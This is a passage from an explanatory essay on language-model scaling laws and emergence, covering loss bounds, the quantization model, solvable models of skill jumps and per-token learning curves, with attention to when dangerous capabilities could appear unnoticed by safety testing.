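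The other 20% can lag behind, and the theorem does not identify them. It also assumes that skills combine at random, which is more plausible for resolving pronouns than for virology. Arora and Goyal allow for specialized text by dividing the corpus into clusters, such as newspapers, mathematics and code, and weighting each cluster's loss by its size. They say their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within any one cluster.

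A small change in loss may also be enough to make a task score jump. In the twenty-step task described earlier, each step only had to go from 90% to 99% reliable. If each step depends on one token, that improvement lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.095 nats per token. By the d/p bound, even a skill that makes up almost half the text could improve that much in one fourfold step.

### Decisive tokens

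Even a general ability may make up only a small share of the total loss, because it can be useful in every kind of document and still matter at very few positions in each.

Arora and Goyal discuss an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that cannot tell gives each of the two answers a probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on a question about who feared violence. But this confusion doesn't make most of the sentence harder to predict.

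Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, found something similar in the model's predictions at a single position. They used a small version of GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier given only the probabilities of about 30 relevant words for the next position was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for one given the model's full internal representation of the review. They note that after a review, most of the probability goes to words that commonly begin a sentence, such as "The". The model could therefore learn to shift a little probability from "boring" to "good" after positive reviews while its loss barely changed.

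Computer code has the same property. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that many programs do the same job with different variable names and layouts, so the next token remains uncertain even when software can check whether the program works. Much of the loss on code comes from choices that don't affect the result, while a few tokens can decide whether the program runs or an exploit succeeds.

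A general ability can improve without visibly changing the total loss. Suppose it matters in one passage out of ten, and in each of those passages it decides one token in 500. It then affects 1 in 5,000 tokens, so a gain of 2 nats on each of them lowers the total loss by 0.0004 nats, well below the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

Understanding usually helps predict more than one token, which makes a new ability harder to miss in the total loss. Arora and Goyal argue that a basic misunderstanding will often cause prediction errors in the surrounding text. If the ability in this example also lowered the loss on every other token in its passages by 0.1 nats, the total would fall by another 0.01 nats, nearly four times the scatter that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. Broad comprehension probably improves predictions throughout a passage in this way. The ability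 to find the one flaw in a long program, or to notice that step 14 of a laboratory protocol will fail, might not, because most of the text is just as predictable to a reader who misses the problem.

### What a low loss guarantees

The d/p bound limits how fast a skill can improve. A second bound limits how badly a model can still perform on a skill once its total loss is low. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P(w) is the true probability that the next token is w, and Q(w) is the model's probability, then

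KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The expected loss at any position is the entropy of the true distribution plus this divergence. For example, a model that gives each side of a fair coin a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it entropy. The model that is evenly split over Winograd's pronoun also has a loss of 0.69 nats, but there the answer is certain, so all of it is KL divergence.

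The average loss over the whole text is therefore the average entropy plus the average KL divergence. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its theory of the loss curve on this identity. If the floor E equals the true entropy, the reducible loss is exactly the average KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) also equates the reducible loss with the KL divergence, under assumptions about what unlimited data and compute would achieve.

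KL divergence is never negative, so a good result on one group of tokens cannot cancel a bad result on another. If the reducible loss is R and a skill's tokens make up a share p of the text, the average KL divergence on those tokens is at most R/p. Saunshi and colleagues use the same reasoning for text classification and note that a task with a share of 0.001 could have 1,000 times the average error if the rest of the text has none.

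With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats. This limits the remaining error on a skill with a 20% share of the tokens to at most 0.8 nats per token. For a skill with a 1% share, the limit is 16 nats, but even a model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have an error of at most 10.8 nats. The total loss therefore gives no useful limit for skills with a share below about 1.5%. To guarantee an error under 0.1 nats on a skill with a share of 1 in 100,000, the reducible loss would have to fall to one millionth of a nat. If the corrected formula held that far, this would take roughly 10^29 times Chinchilla's compute.

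Saunshi and colleagues turn this kind of bound into a guarantee about a task. Using the model's predictions, a simple classifier can achieve an error of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

where ε is the reducible loss, γ is roughly the task's share of the text, τ is the error that would remain with perfect next-word probabilities, and B limits the weight that the classifier can put on any word. On one of the error scales they allow, a classifier that never commits to an answer scores 1. With B = 1 and Chinchilla's reducible loss, the second term is 0.56 even if the task makes up the whole of the text, and about 18 if its share is 0.001.

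They regard this as the worst case, since a model's errors may be spread more evenly, and they prove a tighter bound for when that happens. It seems unwise to assume that errors will be spread evenly for rare and difficult skills, which are presumably among the last a model learns.

Long answers weaken the guarantee further. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that success at sampling N answers and keeping the best depends on coverage, which concerns how often a good answer is at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. The KL divergence over a whole answer puts an upper limit on how often this happens, but that divergence generally grows with the answer's length. At 0.16 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 160 nats, and the bound is uninformative unless N exceeds about 10^70.

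In practice, models do far better than this. When Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs, the KL divergence grew with the length of the problem but coverage did not. The total loss can therefore underestimate what repeated attempts will achieve. It can also improve while coverage gets worse, as happened in one run.

The guarantee also depends on the fitted floor, which can be highly uncertain. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same runs and got a floor of 1.42 nats from the Chinchilla formula and 1.03 nats from a newer one that predicted their largest models better. The difference is more than twice Chinchilla's reducible loss under the corrected fit. The starting values for such fits also follow a convention that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls "entirely heuristic".

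The guarantee limits how bad a model can still be at a skill, but safety depends on how good it might already be at, for example, cyberattacks. As the loss falls, the model must eventually learn every skill that helps it predict the text, but the total loss cannot rule out that it learned a rare one much earlier.

### Behaviour outside the text

Both bounds divide by p, which is zero for an ability that never affects a token in the evaluated text. The bounds then set no limit on how quickly the ability can grow or how much of it remains to be learned.

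This is a practical problem because an AI agent's work does not look much like a web page. When an agent attacks a computer network, it types commands, reads the replies and tries again, and much of the text it must respond to is its own. The held-out text is mostly published human writing, which describes successful attacks but contains few complete records of them that include the failed attempts. A model could therefore become much better at recovering from its own mistakes while its loss on published writing barely changes.

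The theoretical results have the same limitation. Saunshi and colleagues' guarantee does not hold if a task includes text that could never appear in the corpus. Arora and Goyal state that their definition of competence does not cover changes in the kind of text. Chen and colleagues assume that the training data contain good answers to the task with some minimum probability, and their guarantee weakens as that probability shrinks. If the data give a correct answer one time in ten, the limit on the failure rate is ten times as high as it would be if they always gave one.

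Post-training makes the loss an even weaker guide to what a model can do. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, so it may raise the model's success rate at an attack while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or rises.

### A loss that does not let groups lag

If the trouble comes from averaging, developers could train on a different average. In 2022 a forum post, *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, proposed sorting training examples by the ability they call for, such as arithmetic or reading a data format, and then minimizing the sum of the squared group losses:

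Σ (average loss on group g)²

Squaring makes the worst group count most, so training should improve all the groups at similar rates. The hope was that dangerous abilities would then appear gradually enough for people to notice, and that a test of one ability would be a better guide to the others.

The formula also leaves out each group's share of the text, which probably matters more than the squaring. For example, one group might make up 10% of the tokens and have a loss of 2 nats, while another makes up 1 in 100,000 and has a loss of 4. In ordinary training, a small improvement on the large group lowers the total loss 10,000 times as much as the same improvement on the rare one. Under the grouped loss, the improvement on the rare group counts twice as much as the one on the large group. One drawback is that the formula squares the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove,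 so a group of poems gets extra weight just for being unpredictable.

The post treats the choice of groups as the main problem. People who define them by hand have to foresee the abilities they fear. The post therefore suggests computing, for each example, the parameter change that would most reduce the loss on that example, and grouping examples that call for similar changes. But someone still has to choose the number of groups. If there are too many, each covers only a very narrow task. If there are too few, the d/p bound applies again within each group, and a narrow skill can jump without much effect on its group's average.

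Later work on finding such groups has mostly aimed at observing training. *Loss in the Crowd* presents POLCA, a method that clusters examples whose losses change in similar ways during training. On synthetic arithmetic, POLCA recovered clusters that matched recognizable breakthroughs not visible in the total loss.

The author and a commenter disagreed at greater length about transfer between groups. The author thought that if a model improved smoothly at adding numerals and at translating words into numerals, it would be odd if it suddenly got much better at adding numbers written as words. The commenter replied that such transfer is the whole point of large models. Abilities had emerged in larger models trained on about as much text as smaller ones, so the commenter argued that the larger models must have been drawing on what they learned elsewhere. The author answered that he expected transfer,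 but not sharp transfer. If a task needs two abilities and each goes from 50% to 90% reliable, success on the task goes from 25% to 81%, which is steeper but hardly a leap. This argument is reasonable for a task that needs two abilities but much weaker for one that needs twenty.

The commenter also doubted that developers could reweight the data safely. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2022), transformers learned to pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt only when the training data had certain features of natural text, such as many rare categories and items that appear in bursts. Evening out the groups might remove those features and so keep the model from learning this ability. If somebody later trained the model on ordinary text, the missing ability might return quickly. A developer could then release a model that had passed its safety tests, and the first person to fine-tune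 it would suddenly get the dangerous ability. The author accepted that this would be bad, called the approach brittle, and thought there was a good chance that it would reduce performance too much for competing companies to adopt it.

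## Mathematical models in which many jumps add up to a smooth curve

A rare skill can jump without noticeably changing the total loss, but that does not explain why the total would follow a power law if most skills jump. Gwern conjectures that the loss curve is a sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves. Theorists have proposed that such a sum could follow a power law because text uses some skills much more often than others.

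### Learning skills from the most used to the least

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the quanta in order of usefulness, so a larger model gets further down the list. The share of predictions that depend on the *k*th quantum is proportional to *k*^−(1+*a*), where *a* is a positive number. Word frequencies follow a similar rule, known as Zipf's law, with *a* close to zero.

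Suppose that each skill, once learned, lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount. After the model has learned n skills, the reducible loss is that amount times the combined share of tokens belonging to the skills it still lacks. That combined share is roughly proportional to n^−a, so the reducible loss follows a power law in n even though the model learns each skill in a jump.

With a = 0.5, and a gain of 3 nats on each skill's tokens, the numbers are:

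| Rank of the skill | Skill share | Cut in the remaining loss | Fall in total loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012% | 0.05% | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004% | 0.005% | 0.000001 |

The 1,000th skill affects about 1.2 tokens in 100,000, and learning it cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 0.05%. In general, the nth skill cuts it by a fraction of about a/n. Only about the first 56 skills would each lower the total loss by more than 0.0027 nats, the scatter that Ajroldi and colleagues found between training runs. A model that goes from 1,000 skills to 2,000 makes a thousand separate jumps, which together cut the reducible loss by 29%, as the power law predicts.

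Michaud and colleagues relate skills to parameters and data by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters and that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each one. The loss then falls with exponent a as parameters increase, and with the smaller exponent a/(1+a) as data or training steps increase. For a = 0.5, a model that has learned the first 1,000 skills would learn about the first 4,600 with ten times the data.

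The relation between the two exponents can be checked against the Chinchilla fits. The theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25 from the original parameter exponent of 0.339, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.285. It predicts 0.26 from the corrected parameter exponent of 0.348, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.366, which is larger than the parameter exponent when it should be smaller. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the theory treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, larger networks also learn more from the same data.

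Researchers still build on the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint law for model size and data, in which repeating text doesn't help with rare skills that the text lacks. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to architectures that differ in what they can compute.

### The forerunner: a program that only memorizes

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the data exponent for a much simpler learner. Items arrive at random from an endless list, and the program gets an item right if it has seen that item before. If item i has probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

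Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

which adds up, over all items, the chance that the next item is i and that none of the first n was. When the probabilities fall as i^−(1+a), the error falls as n^(−a/(1+a)).

The power law depends on how the items' frequencies are distributed. If the list holds a fixed number of equally common items, the error drops exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/n, which is steeper than the curves in most deep-learning experiments. Hutter also points out that ordinary statistical estimation with a fixed number of parameters gives exponents of 1/2 or 1, which are also too steep to match those experiments. He conjectures that the slower curves need data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something rarer left to learn.

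Each prediction by Hutter's program is either right or wrong, so a learning curve appears only after averaging over many runs or over time within one run. Hutter calls the program "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but believes it captures a true reason for the power law in data.

### A toy task with 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues then built a task of 500 puzzles on which a real neural network behaves much as their theory predicts. The input is a string of 600 zeros and ones, and the first 500 digits identify the puzzle. The network must determine whether three particular digits among the other 100 include an odd or even number of ones. Each puzzle has its own randomly chosen trio, which the network must learn by trial and error. With a = 0.4, the most common puzzle appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, which appears roughly once in each batch of 20,000 examples.

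They trained small networks with a single hidden layer for 200,000 steps. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common puzzles. Earlier work on parity puzzles had found hidden progress inside networks during such flat stretches. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell along a power law, whether they plotted it against steps, network width or the amount of data.

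Not all the measured exponents matched the theory. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the experiment gave about 0.45. A puzzle ten times rarer should have taken ten times as long to learn, but took only about six and a half times as long. The results for network width were noisier than those for data, perhaps because a network's random starting point influences which puzzles it learns.

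The experiment shows that jumps can add up to a smooth curve in an actual network, but it cannot show that they do so in language, because the experimenters put the separate skills and their frequencies into the data. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. In real language models, they found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes rather than just one.

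### Solving for the shape of each jump

The quantization model has nothing to say about how a skill gets from absent to present. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, filled this gap with equations simple enough to solve. They give the learner a ready-made function for each puzzle, so that it has to learn only how strongly to use it. The strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, in imitation of a network with two layers. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the strength grows slowly at first, then feeds on its own growth, and finally levels off at its target. As a fraction of the target, it is

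r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−c·p·t))

where t is training time, p is the skill share, r₀ is the small strength at the start and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. This is the S-shaped curve from the beginning of the discussion of jumps, with a steepness proportional to the skill share.

Because p and t enter only as a product, a skill with one tenth the share takes ten times as long to start improving and ten times as long to finish. The ratio between those two times is therefore the same for every skill. If the strength starts at a thousandth of its target, the training time a little less than doubles while the loss on the skill falls from 90% to 10% of its initial value, whether the skill is the most common one or a million times rarer. A team that tests every thousand steps would collect more intermediate results for the rare skill than for the common one, while a team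 that tests at each doubling of training time would usually get one for either.

In this model, a network that is too small for all the skills learns the most common ones completely, at most one partially, and the rest not at all. The same skill can therefore improve gradually during one long training run but jump between two finished networks of different sizes.

Nam and colleagues tested their equations on a real two-layer network with five puzzles. They fitted one constant to a network that had learned a single puzzle, then used it to predict when the five-puzzle network would learn each skill. They did the same for the amount of data, with a constant of about 800 examples per skill, and for network size, with a constant of about four hidden units per skill. The equations predicted closely when the network would start learning each skill, but it took longer than predicted to finish, because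 the hidden units that share a skill mature at different times. As the amount of data increased, the network's performance changed more abruptly than predicted. A small transformer also learned the skills at times that followed the predicted power of their rank.

The test covered only five skills, and the equations assume squared error and skills that never interact. Still, the result supports a suggestion by Michaud and colleagues that one could forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That frequency is known exactly for a parity puzzle, but to estimate it for finding a flaw in a long program, someone would first have to identify which tokens depend on that skill.

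### Skills that depend on one another

The assumption that skills are independent is least plausible for dangerous tasks, because they usually need many skills together. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quantization hypothesis leaves dependencies between skills largely unexplored, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that arranging the skills in a hierarchy may make more sense.

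Arora and Goyal, who treat each piece of text as needing a few randomly chosen skills, show how a falling loss forces a model to get better at combining skills. Suppose a model makes serious mistakes on at most 10% of the pieces, and further scaling halves its reducible loss, which lowers that limit to 5%. If we join the pieces at random in pairs and count a joined piece as a failure when either half fails, at most 10% of the joined pieces fail. If each original piece needs k skills, each joined piece needs 2k, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. The joined pieces therefore relate to pairs of skills as the original pieces did to single skills before the scaling, so whatever guarantee held for most single skills then holds for most pairs now.

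Under the original Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data. A second such step extends the guarantee to combinations of four skills, and a third to combinations of eight. Arora and Goyal give the example of a model that is good at most of 10,000 single skills after training on ten billion tokens. A larger model trained on ten trillion tokens would be as good at most combinations of eight of those skills. There are about 10^32 such combinations, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of them. A developer who removes every worked example of a dangerous combination from the data therefore can't be sure that the model will be unable to perform it.

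Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually as models and datasets grow. Their theorem gives only a minimum level of performance for most combinations of skills. It does not limit how fast performance on any particular combination can improve, so it does not establish that improvement is gradual.

Nayak and Varshney (2024) conclude in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* that capabilities grow less gradually. They sort skills into levels of difficulty and link two skills on the same level once the pair has appeared together often enough in the training text and the model has learned the easier skills that both require. They also assume that if the text combines skill A with B and B with C, the model can combine A with C.

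Random graphs of this kind have a threshold. While the average skill has fewer than one link, the skills form many small clusters. Above one link, a single giant cluster appears and quickly takes in most of them. The fraction γ of skills inside it satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

where c is the average number of links per skill. A task that needs m skills from this level then succeeds with a probability of at least γ^m. For a task that needs five skills, this minimum is zero at one link per skill, 7% at 1.5 links, 32% at two, 74% at three and 90% at four.

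The score on a task that uses skills from one level therefore jumps when a growing model passes that level's threshold. If the task draws on a broad range of levels, its score averages over many thresholds and rises smoothly. If it draws on a few separate groups of levels, the score rises, stalls and rises again, so a plateau may precede another jump. Nayak and Varshney chose the parameters for these curves as illustrations and did not fit them to any model's scores. The chaining assumption is also strong, because a model that has seen skill A combined with B, and B with C, may still be unable to combine A with C.

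Layers of dependency can also produce an S-shaped curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data generated by a kind of grammar, in which each symbol expands into lower-level symbols over L layers. If there are v symbols and m interchangeable ways to expand each one, the curve reaches its midpoint at around v × m^L training examples, so each extra layer multiplies the data required by m.

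Combining skills can make a test score rise more sharply or more smoothly, depending on how the test uses them. When a task needs every skill at once, the success rates multiply, as in the twenty-step task. Nam and colleagues cite work by Okawa and others in which smoothly improving skills produced a sharply improving combination. Suppose ten skills improve together along the same S-shaped curve. A task that needs all ten reaches 10% success only when each skill is 79% reliable, and 90% success when each is 99% reliable. The task's climb from 10% to 90% takes only about a quarter fewer training steps than a single skill's. The larger effect is the delay, because the task score stays near zero during most of the skills' improvement.

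If a model learns the skills a task requires at different times, it can't do the task until it learns the last one, and its score on the task rises as abruptly as it learns that skill. A test made up of many separate questions, each needing a different skill, averages out the jumps, just as the total loss does. Scores on a broad benchmark can therefore rise steadily while a long attack in the same subject goes from impossible to routine. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite ones, which gives a developer who has correctly listed the components some warning.

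### The same power law without any jumps

Other theories derive the same power law from gradual improvement everywhere. In one family of these theories, the model approximates a smooth function, and Hutter sketches the basic argument. One way to approximate a function of d variables is to divide the space of inputs into a grid of small cells and store one value per cell. With m cells, each has width m^(−1/d), and if the function's steepness is limited, the error shrinks in proportion to that width. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many cells, or 16 times as many if d is 4.

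Text has far too many variables for this to work directly, since the exponent would be close to zero. Hutter reports that Sharma and Kaplan therefore used the dimension of the network's internal representation of the data, which can be much lower than the number of inputs. In this picture, often called the data-manifold account, a larger model makes slightly finer distinctions everywhere, rather than gaining skills that the next smaller model lacks entirely.

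A second family of models, the spectral accounts, breaks the error into independent patterns, or modes, instead of skills. Michaud and colleagues mention Bordelon and others, who did this for kernel methods (a class of learning algorithms that is easier to analyse than neural networks), and Bahri and others, who related the exponents of scaling laws to a power law in the strengths of the modes. In the simplest such models, each mode's error shrinks exponentially at its own rate, without a plateau. The stronger the mode, the sooner its error fades, and with a suitable spread of strengths the total error follows a power law.

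The total loss is a poor guide to how abruptly each skill improves, as a small change to the equations of Nam and colleagues shows. If each skill has one adjustable number instead of a product of two, the feedback disappears and the skill improves fastest at the very start. Training time must then increase 22-fold for the loss on a skill to fall from 90% to 10% of its initial value, compared with slightly less than a doubling in the original equations. Yet the total loss still falls with exponent a/(1+a). In both versions, the loss on a skill depends only on its share multiplied by the training time, and whenever that is true, almost any shape of individual curve gives the same exponent. The shape affects only the constant in front, which a researcher fitting a loss curve would estimate from the data anyway.

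A smooth total loss curve could therefore come from either many separate jumps or a smooth underlying process, and fitting the curve better would not show which. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation, since abilities often improve gradually with scale. Under their framework, this gradual improvement would instead occur because most predictions draw on many skills, each of which jumps at a different point.

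### The measurement that would tell them apart

The theories predict different loss curves for small groups of tokens that depend on the same skill. To compare them, a researcher could choose such groups in advance, save the model often during training, and measure the factor by which training time grows as the reducible loss on each group falls from 90% to 10% of its initial value. The factor is about 2 with two-layer feedback and about 22 with independent modes that fade exponentially. It would be 729 if the loss on every group followed the same power law as the total loss, with exponent 1/3.

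Choosing the groups because their curves look abrupt would bias the answer, and so would relying on one run, since an apparent jump in a single token's loss may be noise. Michaud and colleagues suggest training models of each size several times with different random seeds and checking whether the average loss declines smoothly. The individual runs also need checking, because a skill that jumps at a different moment in each run will look gradual in the average.

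A sharp drop in loss that recurs across runs would be strong evidence against purely gradual improvement. Gradual curves are harder to interpret, because a group of tokens that draws on fifty skills would improve gradually even if each skill were all-or-nothing. A sharp drop also doesn't show what the model has learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* points out that a sudden change on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones acquired together, and telling these apart would require examining the network's internal workings.

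The factor by which training time grows during a climb is enough for scheduling safety tests. A developer who tests after every fourfold increase in training time would get two or three tests during a climb that takes a 22-fold increase, but often none during one that takes a doubling.

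## The loss on individual tokens during real pretraining

In real text, nobody knows in advance which tokens depend on the same skill, so researchers have mostly studied single tokens. They save many copies of a model during training and record each copy's loss on the same tokens in the same contexts.

Early studies found that these per-token curves differ greatly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) cite 2023 work by Xia and others as evidence that the loss on individual examples can depart from the average trend. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) describe models as learning n-grams (short sequences of consecutive tokens) early in pretraining, then gradually refining the rarer ones. They also argue that a model has to acquire some capabilities before others. According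 to Wang and colleagues, Chang's team found that a token's curve is similar when the model is trained again, so its timing is not due only to the random seed. These studies did not model how the separate curves produce the total loss.

### One S-shaped curve per token

Wang and colleagues set out to do this at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, with more than 110 pretraining runs. The training text mixed Chinese and English and included books, papers, mathematics and code. They measured every model on a fixed validation set from the same mixture. The runs cover the three axes described earlier:

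| Axis | Model size | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion | a handful |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion | 60 |

For each token they fitted a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve used earlier to illustrate jumps, turned upside down because loss falls:

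ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The position a, steepness λ and midpoint τ are as before, and Wang and colleagues call τ the token's learning time. Δ is the size of the drop, and ℓ_post is the loss at which the token settles. For example, if ℓ_post = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the token's loss falls from 2.5 to 0.5 nats, and the probability the model gives it rises from 8% to 61%. The fit also allows a negative Δ, for tokens that the model gets worse at predicting.

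In the displayed curves, the loss on a token stays roughly level, falls during a limited part of training, and then stays roughly level again. The drop for a given token came at about the same time in three runs with different random seeds. Learning times varied widely between tokens, and the number of tokens learned at each stage fell approximately as a power law as training went on.

### Rebuilding the total loss

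To find out what gives the total curve its shape, Wang and colleagues worked with its slope. The slope of one token's sigmoid is a single bump, or pulse, which is centred on τ and has an area of Δ. The slope of the total loss is the average of all these pulses. They lined the pulses up at their centres, averaged them into one standard pulse g, and then put a copy of g at every token's learning time:

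rate at which L falls at a ≈ average over tokens of g(a − τᵢ)

This keeps only the time at which the model learns each token. The rebuilt slope still followed the measured one closely along all three axes. In a check on a 19-million-parameter model, with four combinations of training text and tokenizer, the rebuilt slope accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the measured slope.

The power law then follows from the distribution of learning times. If the number of tokens learned around time τ falls as τ^−(1+α), and the pulses are narrow, the slope of the total loss falls as a^−(1+α) and the reducible loss falls as a^−α.

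They also tested this on artificial arithmetic, where they could control the difficulty. They trained a small transformer to evaluate expressions with one to ten operations modulo 23. When all lengths were equally common, the total loss fell almost linearly instead of following a power law, although the loss on individual answers still dropped abruptly. So the mix of easy and hard examples can determine the shape of the total curve, as the quantization model assumes.

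The agreement on real text is weaker evidence for abrupt learning than it may seem. The total loss is the average of the token losses, so any family of curves that fits the tokens reasonably well will also reproduce the total. Replacing the individual pulses with a standard one is a more demanding test, because it works only if the loss drops by about as much on tokens learned late as on those learned early. But a pulse of another shape would work just as well, provided it was narrow compared with the time over which the number of newly learned tokens changes.

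### What the model learns late

The appendix compares average learning times for different kinds of text. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages are learned first, followed by mathematics and factual knowledge, then question-answering and explicit reasoning, and finally code. Rare tokens are learned later than common ones.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much preceding text the model needs to achieve 90% of its usual performance on each token. The more it needs, the later it learns the token, and this trend continues beyond 256 tokens of context. Chang and colleagues had found only a marginal relationship in the same direction.

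This ordering matters for cyberattacks, which depend on code, reasoning and details spread over long passages. A model apparently learns such text when the total loss is already falling slowly. The drops on code are also slightly larger and steeper, with median size 5% and median steepness 14% above the overall medians. However, these figures cover all code tokens, and only a few of those decide whether a program works.

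Learning times also depend on the training mixture. Wang and colleagues took a model at step 2,000 and gave it more of the documents whose tokens an earlier model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Its validation loss fell 11% faster. In the arithmetic task, they moved ten percentage points of the mixture to examples that the model was due to learn next, and the model reached a set target 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The individual drops in loss came earlier, but their peak slopes hardly changed. A forecast of when a model will acquire an ability therefore holds only if the training mixture stays similar.

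### How abrupt the drops are

Wang and colleagues report a median λ of 0.313, so the middle 80% of a typical token's drop in loss takes about 14 units (4.4/λ), but they don't say what the unit is. If it is the gap between two consecutive saved copies of the model, 14 units would be 14% of a run with 100 copies, which is fairly gradual, or 1.4% of a run with 1,000 copies, which is sudden. The median λ alone therefore isn't enough to tell how quickly a typical token is learned.

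Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the average pulse looked nearly the same in each. If the pulses all take the same number of steps, late drops are very short compared with the training that came before them. A drop 14 units wide and centred on unit 20 lasts from 13 to 27, so the total amount of training roughly doubles during the drop. If the same drop is centred on unit 200, it lasts from 193 to 207, and training increases by only 7%. A team that tests at every doubling of training would usually run no test during the later drop.

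This conflicts with the equations of Nam and colleagues, in which a skill that takes ten times as long to start improving also takes ten times as long to finish. The conflict may arise because real tokens do not behave like parity puzzles. It may also come from noise, since a sigmoid fitted to a fluctuating curve can match a random jump a few checkpoints wide, whether the jump occurs early or late in the run.

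The typical drop is also small. The median is 0.815, which, if the losses are in nats, multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3, for example from 20% to 45%. Going from near failure to near success takes a drop of about 3 nats. The arithmetic task produces drops of that size, because the model starts by guessing among 23 answers, with a loss of 3.1 nats, and ends with a loss close to zero. The typical real token therefore doesn't go from failure to success, though some tokens with larger drops may.

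An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of nearly 11 nats on every token. A fall of 0.8 nats is therefore a small part of the drop in loss on a typical token over the whole run. Most of that drop presumably comes early, before the total loss starts to follow its power law.

Fitting a sigmoid also assumes part of the conclusion. The fit returns one midpoint and one steepness for any falling curve, even a straight line, and cannot represent a token whose loss falls in two separate stages. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to pick out the main event in a noisy curve and do not claim that learning follows it exactly. Based on how the curves look, they reject the alternative that each token's loss falls as its own power law.

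*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* interprets similar data differently. It also follows the loss on individual validation tokens, using versions of OLMo-2, an openly published language model, trained on several different numbers of tokens. The curves varied widely and were often noisy, and no obvious formula fit them all. The fitted power laws typically sloped downward. Fitting both sigmoids and power laws to the same tokens' curves, then testing them on checkpoints left out of the fitting, would show which describes the curves better.

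The curves that Wang and colleagues display don't settle the question, because they chose them for clarity. The largest set has 50 tokens, five from each tenth of the range of learning times, which they describe as "high-signal" examples. But they have also published a million token curves and their code, so others can check how many look like the ones in the figures.

As further evidence of similarity, they compare the average pulse for each kind of text with the overall average. On a scale where 1 means an identical shape, every kind scores at least 0.999. But averaging over many tokens removes most of the individual variation, and the score is not very sensitive to differences in shape. Two bell curves whose widths differ by 36%, the difference in median steepness between code and English factual text, would still score about 0.98.

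Together, these results indicate that the loss on many tokens falls unevenly, at times that differ from token to token and are broadly repeatable. It is much less certain that most tokens are learned in a single short step.

### From tokens to skills

Even when the loss on individual tokens drops sharply, the skill they reflect may improve gradually. Suppose a skill affects 1,000 tokens in the validation text, and the loss on each falls within a single step. If those steps are spread over half of the run, the per-skill loss declines gradually over that period. It falls suddenly only if the loss on most of the 1,000 tokens drops at the same time. The decline could well be gradual for a model that learns a thousand separate facts about chemistry, and might be sudden for one that learns a general method of calculation.

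Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. They compared seven models from the openly published Pythia family on about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. On most tokens the loss improved at several points as model size increased, so most tokens are polygenic if skills are discrete at all.

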